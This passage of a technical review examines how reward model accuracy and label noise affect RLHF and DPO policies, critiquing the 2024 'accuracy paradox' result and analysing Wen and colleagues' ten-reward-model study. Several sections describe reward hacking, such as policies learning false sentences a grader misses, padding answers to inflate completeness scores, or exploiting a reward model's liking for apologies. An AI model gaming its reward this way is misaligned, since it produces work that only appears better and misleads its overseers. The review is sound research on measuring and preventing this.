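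Tests from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree with the earlier DPO results. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons, using a recipe from *PLC-DPO* (2026). A strong reward model compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two sets of answers were equally good.

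| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO lost about four points for each of the first two increases in the flip rate and seven for the third. The variants change the loss function to allow for wrong labels. cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. cDPO treats every label as slightly uncertain and did worse than ordinary DPO. rDPO adjusts the loss function so that random flips cancel out on average, and it recovered some of the lost points. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which adjust each comparison according to the policy's own probabilities, lost nothing even at 30%.

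It is less clear why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO work. When 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, the same percentages of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, as would happen by chance. RW-DPO did better than chance but detected fewer than a third of the flips. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage may have little to do with repairing labels. They achieved these win rates with slightly lower accuracy on clean preference pairs, so a team choosing by accuracy alone could have rejected the better policies.

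Flipped labels do lower accuracy in some cases. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) measured how often the trained policy's own probabilities ranked test pairs correctly, and found that this accuracy dropped sharply as the flip rate rose. DPO and SimPO, a related method, were the most sensitive.

Other experiments made the labels more accurate instead of less. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find suspect human labels and reversed them before running DPO. Reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. Reversing 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries raised it only from 59.4% to 60.2%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models trained on a cleaner subset of HH-RLHF can also lead to better policies under reinforcement learning.

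### Kinds of error, amount of optimization and choice of algorithm

The same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. In Wu's experiments, flipping the labels on close pairs did the most harm, while reversing the clearest 30% of pairs left the reward model's signal largely intact. Yet Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between random flips and errors concentrated on close pairs. Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the reward model the opposite preference, whereas Gao, Alon and Metzler's simulated annotator became less certain as the answers got closer but never picked the worse answer more than half the time. Consistent annotator mistakes are more like Wu's reversal.

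The kind of error also determines whether filtering helps. When errors fell mostly on close pairs, Gao, Alon and Metzler improved the policy by discarding pairs with confidence below 80%, even though this removed more than half the data. When the flips were random, filtering left the error rate unchanged and didn't help. They calculated confidence from the gold reward, which a real team doesn't have, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

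Limiting optimization can avoid a downturn, but the usual controls don't work equally well in every setting. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold reward available at a given KL distance. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's DPO experiments, a stronger penalty didn't offset wrong labels and sometimes made the policy worse. Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO doesn't remove the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how win rates change under DPO and similar methods.

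Changing how the policy uses the reward model can make a bigger difference. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels and trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The models reached 60 to 75% accuracy. Giving each answer the lowest of its five scores kept best-of-N performance from declining up to N = 12,500, while averaging the scores did not. An answer that benefits from one reward model's error usually gets a lower score from another, but taking the lowest score would not remove an error that all five learned from the labels.

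Coste and colleagues ran PPO against reward models trained on the same flipped labels. With a single reward model, preventing a downturn in gold reward took a KL penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward the policy reached. When they used the lowest score from five reward models, a penalty of only 0.01 was enough, and it did not noticeably reduce gold reward.

New labels can correct errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept receiving labels. The agents trained on frozen models learned behavior that raised the reward model's score while lowering the game score. When labeling continued, annotators could rate such behavior lower once it became common. Performance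 still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels were noisy.

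## The 2024 experiment in which moderately accurate reward models won

The experiments with gold rewards suggest that a better reward model lets a policy improve further before overoptimization sets in. But in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that their policies did best with moderately accurate reward models and worse with the most accurate ones they tested.

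### Reward models saved at different points in training

The experiment uses QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. It has 3,853 training questions. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, for which annotators marked the mistakes in a model's answers. The questions are ambiguous. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers because the office changed hands that July.

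Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model for this dataset. The relevance model checks each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The factuality model checks whether each sentence is false or unsupported by the passages, and the completeness model scores the whole answer by how much of the necessary information it contains. All three use Longformer, a network designed to process long texts. To get reward models of different accuracy, the team saved them at different points in training, in some cases after only two steps.

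For relevance and factuality, accuracy here means the share of individual judgments that match the annotators'. For completeness, it is the usual pairwise accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the model that graded the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 64–77% | 68% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 49–69% | 52% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 50% | 70.9% |

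The guessing figures for factuality and relevance assume that the test data has the same balance of labels as Wu and colleagues' training data. In that training data, 3,411 sentences had no factual error and 1,600 had one, so labelling every sentence correct would be right 68% of the time. The least accurate reward models therefore did worse than guessing, the most accurate were still wrong 23% to 31% of the time, and "moderate" accuracy lies between the two.

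The policies were T5 language models of three sizes, the largest with 770 million parameters. Each was fine-tuned on example answers, then trained with PPO. Training stopped if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed a threshold, to limit exploitation of the reward model.

### A different explanation for each task

Chen and colleagues report that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies in all three tasks and at all three policy sizes. They present the scores as surfaces on three-dimensional plots, without a table, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

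To explain the result, the researchers compared the reward model that produced the best policy with the most accurate one. The table shows how the two differed when training T5-small, the smallest policy.

| Task | Average reward | Spread of rewards | Average KL divergence | Spread of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | higher | wider | lower | narrower |
| Factuality | higher | narrower | higher | narrower |
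| Completeness | lower | wider | higher | wider |

Chen and colleagues argue that the best reward model for each task gives rewards that suit that task. For example, they say that higher and more varied rewards encourage the policy to explore relevant answers, while lower but varied rewards help assess completeness thoroughly. But no column of the table has the same entry for all three tasks, and filling in the table by coin toss would produce at least one such column 68% of the time. With a separate explanation for each task, almost any pattern could have seemed to fit. They also describe the rewards as more varied for both relevance and factuality, although they had reported less variation for factuality.

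The factuality pattern may have a simpler cause. The policy receives +0.5 for each sentence that the reward model approves and −0.5 for each one it rejects. For a reward of plus or minus w and an approval rate of p,

$$\text{mean} = w(2p-1), \qquad \text{variance} = w^2 - \text{mean}^2$$

If the reward model approves 70% of sentences, the mean reward is 0.2 and the variance is 0.21. If it approves 80%, the mean rises to 0.3 and the variance falls to 0.16. A reward model that approves more sentences will therefore give higher and less varied rewards, whether or not the extra approvals are correct. One that approved everything would give the policy half a point per sentence, so the policy could increase its reward only by writing more sentences.

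*Elephant in the Room*, also from 2024, compared PPO training with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the lowest average reward during training produced the best policy, and the one that gave the highest produced the worst. Better reward models did lead to better policies in this experiment, according to both GPT-4 and human evaluators.

### Graders no better than the reward models they judged

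The final scores came from three other reward models, which Chen and colleagues call independent and highly accurate. Each was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model under test. Their accuracies match those of Wu and colleagues' reward models to the decimal, so they are probably the same models. If so, they have the same architecture as the reward models under test and were trained on the same annotations.

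Noisy labels explain only some of the graders' errors. Two annotators agreed on 92% of sentences when judging factuality and 83% of sentence parts when judging relevance, both well above the graders' accuracy.

A weak grader shrinks the measured differences between policies, much as noisy test labels do for reward models. Suppose a share t of a policy's sentences are factually correct, and the grader approves correct sentences with probability s and false ones with probability f. The policy's score is then

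$$\text{score} = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Wu and colleagues also report an F1 score for the factuality model, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Together with the model's accuracy, this implies that s is about 80% and f about 28%, again assuming the balance of the training labels. A policy with 70% of its sentences correct would score 65%, and one with 80% correct would score 70%, so the score would rise only half as much as the share of correct sentences.

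The values of s and f can also change during training. If the first policy learns to write the kind of false sentence that the grader misses, and f rises to 48%, its score rises to 71%. It then appears slightly better than the policy that gets 80% of its sentences right, although its own sentences are no more accurate than before.

Something similar happened with completeness when Wu and colleagues left the relevance model out of training. The policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became 76% longer. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, while the share of text that the relevance model classed as acceptable fell from 52% to 25%. A policy can get a high completeness score by writing far too much. Chen and colleagues don't report how long their best policies' answers were, or whether a gain on one task came with a loss on another.

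However, errors shared with the grader should have favored the most accurate reward model. If that model was nearly identical to the grader, training on it was close to training on the final score, yet it lost. The graders' weakness makes the result unreliable, but it doesn't explain why moderately accurate reward models won.

### Training time, scale and chance

Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, so that what the policy learns carries over poorly to new questions. Their design can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of training time. With Wu and colleagues' batch sizes, the last reward models saved had gone through their training data roughly 11 times for factuality, 24 for relevance and 20 for completeness. Such repetition can change how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar answers even if its accuracy on familiar ones holds up. Chen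 and colleagues leave tests on unfamiliar material to future work. The annotated answers came from T5-large, so accuracy on them may be a poor guide to how well a reward model judges answers from T5-small, the policy in their main plots.

The scale of the scores may also have changed. In the relevance and factuality tasks, every approval earned the same reward, so confidence had no direct effect, but completeness scores varied continuously. The published settings list one standard deviation, 8.3, for normalizing completeness scores. If the team used it for every completeness model, a model saved early in training whose scores had a standard deviation of only 1 would have produced rewards about an eighth as large as intended. The KL penalty would then have been about eight times as strong relative to the rewards, and the comparison would partly have been between different amounts of optimization.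 The KL threshold may also have stopped some runs earlier than others.

Chance could explain much of the rest. The appendix lists a single random seed, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for the policy scores. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs on the same dataset, and Shang and colleagues used three runs for each reward model. Scores can vary widely between runs. When *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) repeated one training run with a second seed, the two policies scored 0.838 and 0.905, after starting from an average of 0.731.

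Picking the best result from many makes this problem worse. Suppose ten reward models produce equally good policies, and luck alone determines which policy scores highest. The most accurate reward model then has a one in ten chance of winning, and a 39% chance of never winning across nine independent combinations of task and policy size. Ten is only an example, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many reward models they compared. Their nine results also share reward models and graders, so they provide less evidence than nine independent experiments would.

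The experiment shows that the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out data may not produce the policy with the highest score. A team deciding when to stop training a reward model should therefore be wary of relying on accuracy alone. But the experiment doesn't establish that greater accuracy harms a policy, or that developers should aim for moderate accuracy. The paper's subtitle, "When Better Reward Models Don't Yield Better Language Models", equates accuracy with quality. No people judged the final answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

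In Wu and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, by contrast, the more accurate reward models produced the better policy. They trained one policy with a reward model that predicted overall human preferences with 57.2% accuracy, and another with the three specialized models, whose accuracies ranged from 69.6% to 77.8%. Human evaluators found the second policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, and found fewer factual errors in its answers. Accuracy was not the only difference between the reward models, because the specialized ones also gave the policy feedback on which parts of an answer were wrong.

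### Later experiments with better graders

There is little sign of a paradox at the low end of the accuracy range. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, used an untrained language model as the reward model. Its accuracy was near chance, and the policy became worse than it was at the start.

Differences in accuracy among mid-range reward models often have little effect on the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. In one set of PPO runs, Malik and colleagues used four reward models that scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, and all four policies scored between 59.5 and 60.4. In these results, policy performance seems to level off as accuracy rises rather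 than peak at moderate accuracy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a better test of more accurate reward models because its graders were stronger than the models that supplied the rewards. The rewards came from verifiers, AI models that check whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The weaker verifier agreed with the panel of graders on 76 to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one agreed on 92%. The panel's scores for the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, while its scores for the other policy were still rising at the end of training, when they reached 0.316. The stronger verifier reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues' most accurate reward models were closer in accuracy to the weaker verifier, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

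Even a strong panel can be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also grades policies with a stronger verifier, notes that agreement with that verifier does not prove a judgment correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using tasks that have an exact checker. Training on the exact reward raised the policy's average score from 0.731 to 0.871, so perfect accuracy did not prevent the policy from learning.

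The same experiment partly supports Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the spread of rewards. A policy trained with a checker that looked only at the final decision, not the reasons for it, ended at 0.714, even though its training reward reached the maximum. In 137 of 150 steps, the compared answers all earned the same reward, so the policy received no learning signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance can make training slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

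Less accurate reward models sometimes train better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that its largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best Arena Hard scores, but that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to encourage longer answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, concludes that accuracy measured before training only coarsely predicts the direction of the results. It cites a case in which a judge working from a checklist trained better policies than more accurate specialized reward models. The checklist may have helped in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, so lowering a reward model's accuracy probably wouldn't bring the same benefit.

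## Ten reward models with known error rates and the policies they produced

A convincing test of whether reward model accuracy predicts policy quality needs many reward models, a policy optimized for each one and a known gold reward. Xueru Wen, Jie Lou and colleagues ran such a test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (ICLR 2025). They trained ten reward models on labels with known error rates and used each in turn as the gold reward.

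### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 comparisons and made ten versions with different shares of the labels flipped. The flips overlapped, so versions with 5% and 15% of the labels flipped would differ on only 10% of the comparisons. Every reward model started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct language model.

Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, or imperfect substitutes for it. This gave 90 pairs of a gold model and a proxy. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench comparisons on which it preferred the same answer as the gold model.

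The policy also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team optimized it against each reward model by best-of-N, with N at 1,280 for each of 2,733 prompts, and separately by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome by the normalised drop ratio, or NDR:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.2, the NDR is 0.6, because the proxy produced 60% of the improvement that the gold model did. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy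 worse. The ratio can't exceed 1 under best-of-N, where choosing by gold reward always returns the best sample, but it can under PPO, because a training run on the gold reward can itself go badly.

### How closely accuracy tracked the outcome

| Measure of the link between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (between ranks) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation (fit to a straight line) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
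| Kendall correlation (agreement on order) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall figures mean that if two of the 90 pairs are drawn at random, the one with higher accuracy also has the better outcome about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO. Wen and colleagues expected a weaker link under PPO because best-of-N is more stable and stays closer to the starting policy.

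Outcomes still varied considerably among pairs of similar accuracy. As a rough estimate from the Pearson correlations, predicting the NDR from accuracy with a straight line narrows the spread of outcomes by about a third under best-of-N and by less than a quarter under PPO.

The last row of the table is closer to the decision a team makes. For each gold model, the researchers took the most accurate of the nine proxies and found where its policy ranked. A first place counted as 1, a second place as 1/2, a third as 1/3 and so on. Choosing a proxy at random would average 0.31, so accuracy clearly helped. But if each of the ten gold models counts equally, the most accurate proxy produced the best policy for at most four of them where the average is 0.52, and at most five where it is 0.63. These averages don't show how much reward a wrong choice lost. The loss may have been small, because the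 reward models trained on the most similar labels probably produced similar policies.

### What independent errors would do

To see how well accuracy should predict results in the best case, suppose a reward model's errors are as harmless as possible: its score is the gold reward plus a normally distributed error that is independent of the gold reward. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the gold reward, then ρ² is the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the score. By the formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, ρ² is also the share of the apparent gain in the reward model's score that is real.

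Accuracy depends only on ρ. For two randomly chosen answers, the gap in gold reward and the gap in score are both normal with an average of zero, and their correlation is also ρ. Two such gaps can be written as

$$\text{gold gap} \propto X, \qquad \text{score gap} \propto \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Y$$

where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Now plot X and Y as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The gold gap changes sign along one line through the origin, the score gap changes sign along another, and the lines cross at an angle of arccos ρ. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines, which together fill a share arccos(ρ)/π of the plane. Therefore

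$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \cos\big(\pi\,(1 - \text{accuracy})\big)$$

Wen and colleagues wrote the same relation as an integral and solved it numerically.

The correlation ρ is also the expected NDR under best-of-N. With N at 1,280, the chosen answer's score is on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Its gold reward is then on average 3.3ρ standard deviations above the mean gold reward, compared with 3.3 if the answer had been chosen by gold reward. The ratio is ρ for any N, and also for policies that maximize the KL-penalized objective, compared at equal KL divergence.

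| Accuracy | Expected NDR (ρ) | Share of the proxy's gain that is real (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With errors of this kind, the reward model's accuracy carries over well to the policy. A policy trained with a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly gets about four fifths of the available improvement. A third of the gain in that reward model's own score is not real improvement, but this matters only to someone who relies on the score to measure progress. Each extra point of accuracy helps, although less as accuracy rises, and more optimization never lowers the expected gold reward.

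### Signs of structured error

If the ten reward models had differed only by independent normal errors, ranking them by accuracy would have put the policies they produced in almost exactly the right order of quality. Chance in the choice of test comparisons explains some of the gap between the correlation of 0.75 and a perfect 1, but probably not most of it, because the correlation levelled off when Wen and colleagues enlarged the test set.

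Accuracy stays the same if the gold model and the proxy swap roles, since it only counts how often they prefer the same answer. If the scores were normally distributed, the NDR under best-of-N would stay the same too. In the experiment, accuracy was symmetrical, but the NDR showed no obvious symmetry, and its values were more extreme under PPO. No test based on how often two models agree could predict which assignment of roles would give the better outcome.

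The researchers also compared their normalized best-of-N results with the predicted curve for ρ² and found outliers. If normalizing gave both sets of scores the same spread, the right prediction was ρ, so the curve may have been somewhat too low. But that error would shift the points systematically, which wouldn't explain why pairs of similar accuracy behaved differently. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, optimizing against the proxies caused almost no decline in gold reward. When the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as gold, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy, and independent normal errors can't produce such a fall.

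In that case the gold model had learned from wrong labels, so a falling score from it doesn't necessarily mean that people would have liked the answers less.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy could reach any average score while staying very close to the starting model, by occasionally writing an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, and its answers would be no better on average. The scores that the reward model Starling-7B-alpha gave to 16,000 sampled answers looked approximately normal, so heavy tails are probably not the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues think declines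 like those in the overoptimization experiments happen because the errors depend on quality.

The dependence can be subtle. In an example based on theirs, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and scores all other answers exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and the reward model ranks about 70% of pairs correctly. The table compares it with an equally accurate reward model whose errors are independent of quality.

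| Answers that score above | Average quality, independent errors | Average quality, errors only on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Mild selection works equally well with both. Under strong selection, the top scores in the last column belong almost entirely to ordinary answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality goes to zero as the threshold rises. With these numbers, average quality eventually rises back towards 1 but never exceeds it, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising.

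Structured errors in real reward models tend to be more mundane. A reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Because this error recurs whenever an answer apologizes, a policy can learn to exploit it, which it could not do if the error were drawn independently for each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on lists of grading criteria. The policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the score it was trained on rose to 72%.

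Random label errors can also lead to structured errors in a reward model's scores, because the model generalizes from its training data. In Wu's experiments, randomly flipping labels strengthened the smaller reward model's preference for long answers. The reward models in this experiment may therefore have made structured errors, even though the label errors were random by design.

### Which comparisons make a better test

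How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended on which answers the test compared. Wen and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results best when it paired very good answers with middling ones. Their explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell good answers apart.

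Replacing RewardBench's original test answers with answers from the policy's own starting model raised the Spearman correlation slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it under best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64.

The choice of test prompts also mattered, at least under best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts was the worst of the five predictors of mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results kept falling, while paraphrasing had less effect under best-of-N.

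Adding more answers per prompt raised the Spearman correlation slightly. With two randomly sampled answers, the correlation was 0.64 under both best-of-N and PPO. With five answers and all ten comparisons between them, it was 0.66 under best-of-N and 0.67 under PPO. More elaborate ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69. Yet RewardBench's original pairs had done better than all of these under best-of-N with only two answers per prompt, so the choice of answers seems to matter more than their number. When the team simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons they could label, extra answers still helped under best-of-N, though the benefit of each addition shrank quickly, but they made no significant difference under PPO.

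Calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 under best-of-N and 0.06 under PPO. This is unsurprising, because doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its predicted probabilities, and so its calibration, but not which answers best-of-N picks.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found larger effects when they tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems. They measured each model's overoptimization, the gap between its apparent and real gains under best-of-N, and compared it with the model's results on 16 kinds of test. The table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that the test results account for. A reward model passed an item only if it scored the correct solution above every wrong one.

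| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

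The test in the top row, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, had almost no predictive value. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could often pass or fail on length and style alone. Most of the improvement in prediction came from removing that difference and drawing wrong solutions from various models. Adding more wrong solutions helped a little, but three versions of the same one were much less useful than three different ones. Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test only to match overoptimization, because the tests that tracked it most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results.

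### Is the link weak?

The slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* understate the correlation by calling it "positive but weak", as does the abstract in similar words. Most researchers would call rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 moderate to strong, and a team that had to discard half of its candidates would do far better by using accuracy than by choosing at random. "Weak" is a fair description for the harder task of picking the single best reward model, where accuracy failed at least half the time.

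The correlations are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points, because the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and ten PPO-trained policies. One unlucky PPO run would affect 18 pairs, nine in which its policy is being evaluated and nine in which it is the standard of comparison. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from about 0.46 to 0.73. If they were only as informative as ten independent points, it would run from about zero to 0.90. The appropriate interval is presumably somewhere between these two in width.

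In an appendix, Wen and colleagues test the same reward models with different KL penalties, and the results give some idea of how unstable the PPO figure is. With no penalty, nominally the setting of the main experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. They conclude that a moderate penalty makes the outcome more predictable, but this is hard to confirm when two measurements at nominally the same setting differ by 0.13 for no known reason. The penalty also made accuracy worse at picking the best policy, as the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

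Flipped labels are also an unusual way for reward models to differ. All ten started from the same base model and learned from the same comparisons, so a weakness they shared would never be counted as an error, even though people might object to the answers it led the models to accept. Reward models from different laboratories differ in size, base model and data, and they have to match people's judgments, which is harder than agreeing with a closely related model.

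In further best-of-N experiments, Wen and colleagues varied either the base model, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, or the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted results significantly less well when only the data varied. They suggest that those reward models were too similar in accuracy, which would be a case of range restriction. They also used publicly available reward models to choose among 32 answers from Llama-3-Instruct and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts. Higher RewardBench scores generally went with better answers, but reward models with similar scores again led to different results.

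Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Shang and colleagues tried versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it is expected to do to policy gradient training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some cases.

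## Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Policy gradient training is slow when a policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, which can happen even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University worked out the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Shang and colleagues, from the same group, later asked which scoring errors do harm.

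### Correct order, tiny gaps

Suppose a policy can give four answers to the earlier question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Reward model A ranks all four correctly, while reward model B wrongly ranks "a few days" above "three to four days". As before, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage.

| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Push under A | Score from B | Push under B |
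|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A few days" | 50% | 0.98 | −0.0025 | 0.2 | −0.020 |
| "Three to four days" | 40% | 0.99 | +0.0020 | 0.1 | −0.056 |
| "Three to four days, if it goes in soon after cooking" | 9.9% | 1 | +0.0015 | 1 | +0.075 |
| "About two weeks" | 0.1% | 0 | −0.0010 | 0 | −0.0002 |

Both reward models give a score of 1 to the best answer, which mentions putting the rice away soon after cooking. The average score is 0.985 under A and 0.239 under B, so the best answer's advantage is only 0.015 under A but 0.761 under B. Training with B therefore pushes its probability up about 50 times as hard. Training with A even pushes up "three to four days" harder than the best answer, because the policy writes "three to four days" four times as often.

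B ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. It still trains the policy faster, even though its accuracy on pairs of different answers sampled from the policy is only 31%, worse than chance. That accuracy is so low because the one pair B ranks incorrectly is the pair the policy produces most often.

A does better than B under best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. With four samples, the best answer is missing from the set 66% of the time. When it is missing and the samples include both "a few days" and "three to four days", A picks the better of the two and B picks the worse.

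### Reward variance and training time

Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Here r̄(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. In the rice example, the variance is 0.001 under A and 0.066 under B.

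Low variance makes the training signal weak. If every answer has its own adjustable parameter, the push on an answer is the gradient for its parameter, and

$$\sum_y \big[\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)\big]^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r]$$

because squaring a probability never makes it larger. The length of the whole gradient therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores.

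A small gradient at the start would matter less if it could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, because low variance also limits how fast the gradient changes. For policies that write one token at a time, as language models do, the time t needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

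where π₀ is the starting policy and the variance is an average over the training prompts. The constant C depends on the size of the increase, the maximum answer length, the KL penalty and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward used in training. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time rises tenfold. This is only a lower limit, and training can take much longer. For the simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they prove a power of −1/2, so the minimum would rise about 32-fold.

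High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. About 96% of the variance under A comes from the answer "about two weeks", which the policy writes once in a thousand answers. The score for that answer doesn't help the policy choose among the other three answers.

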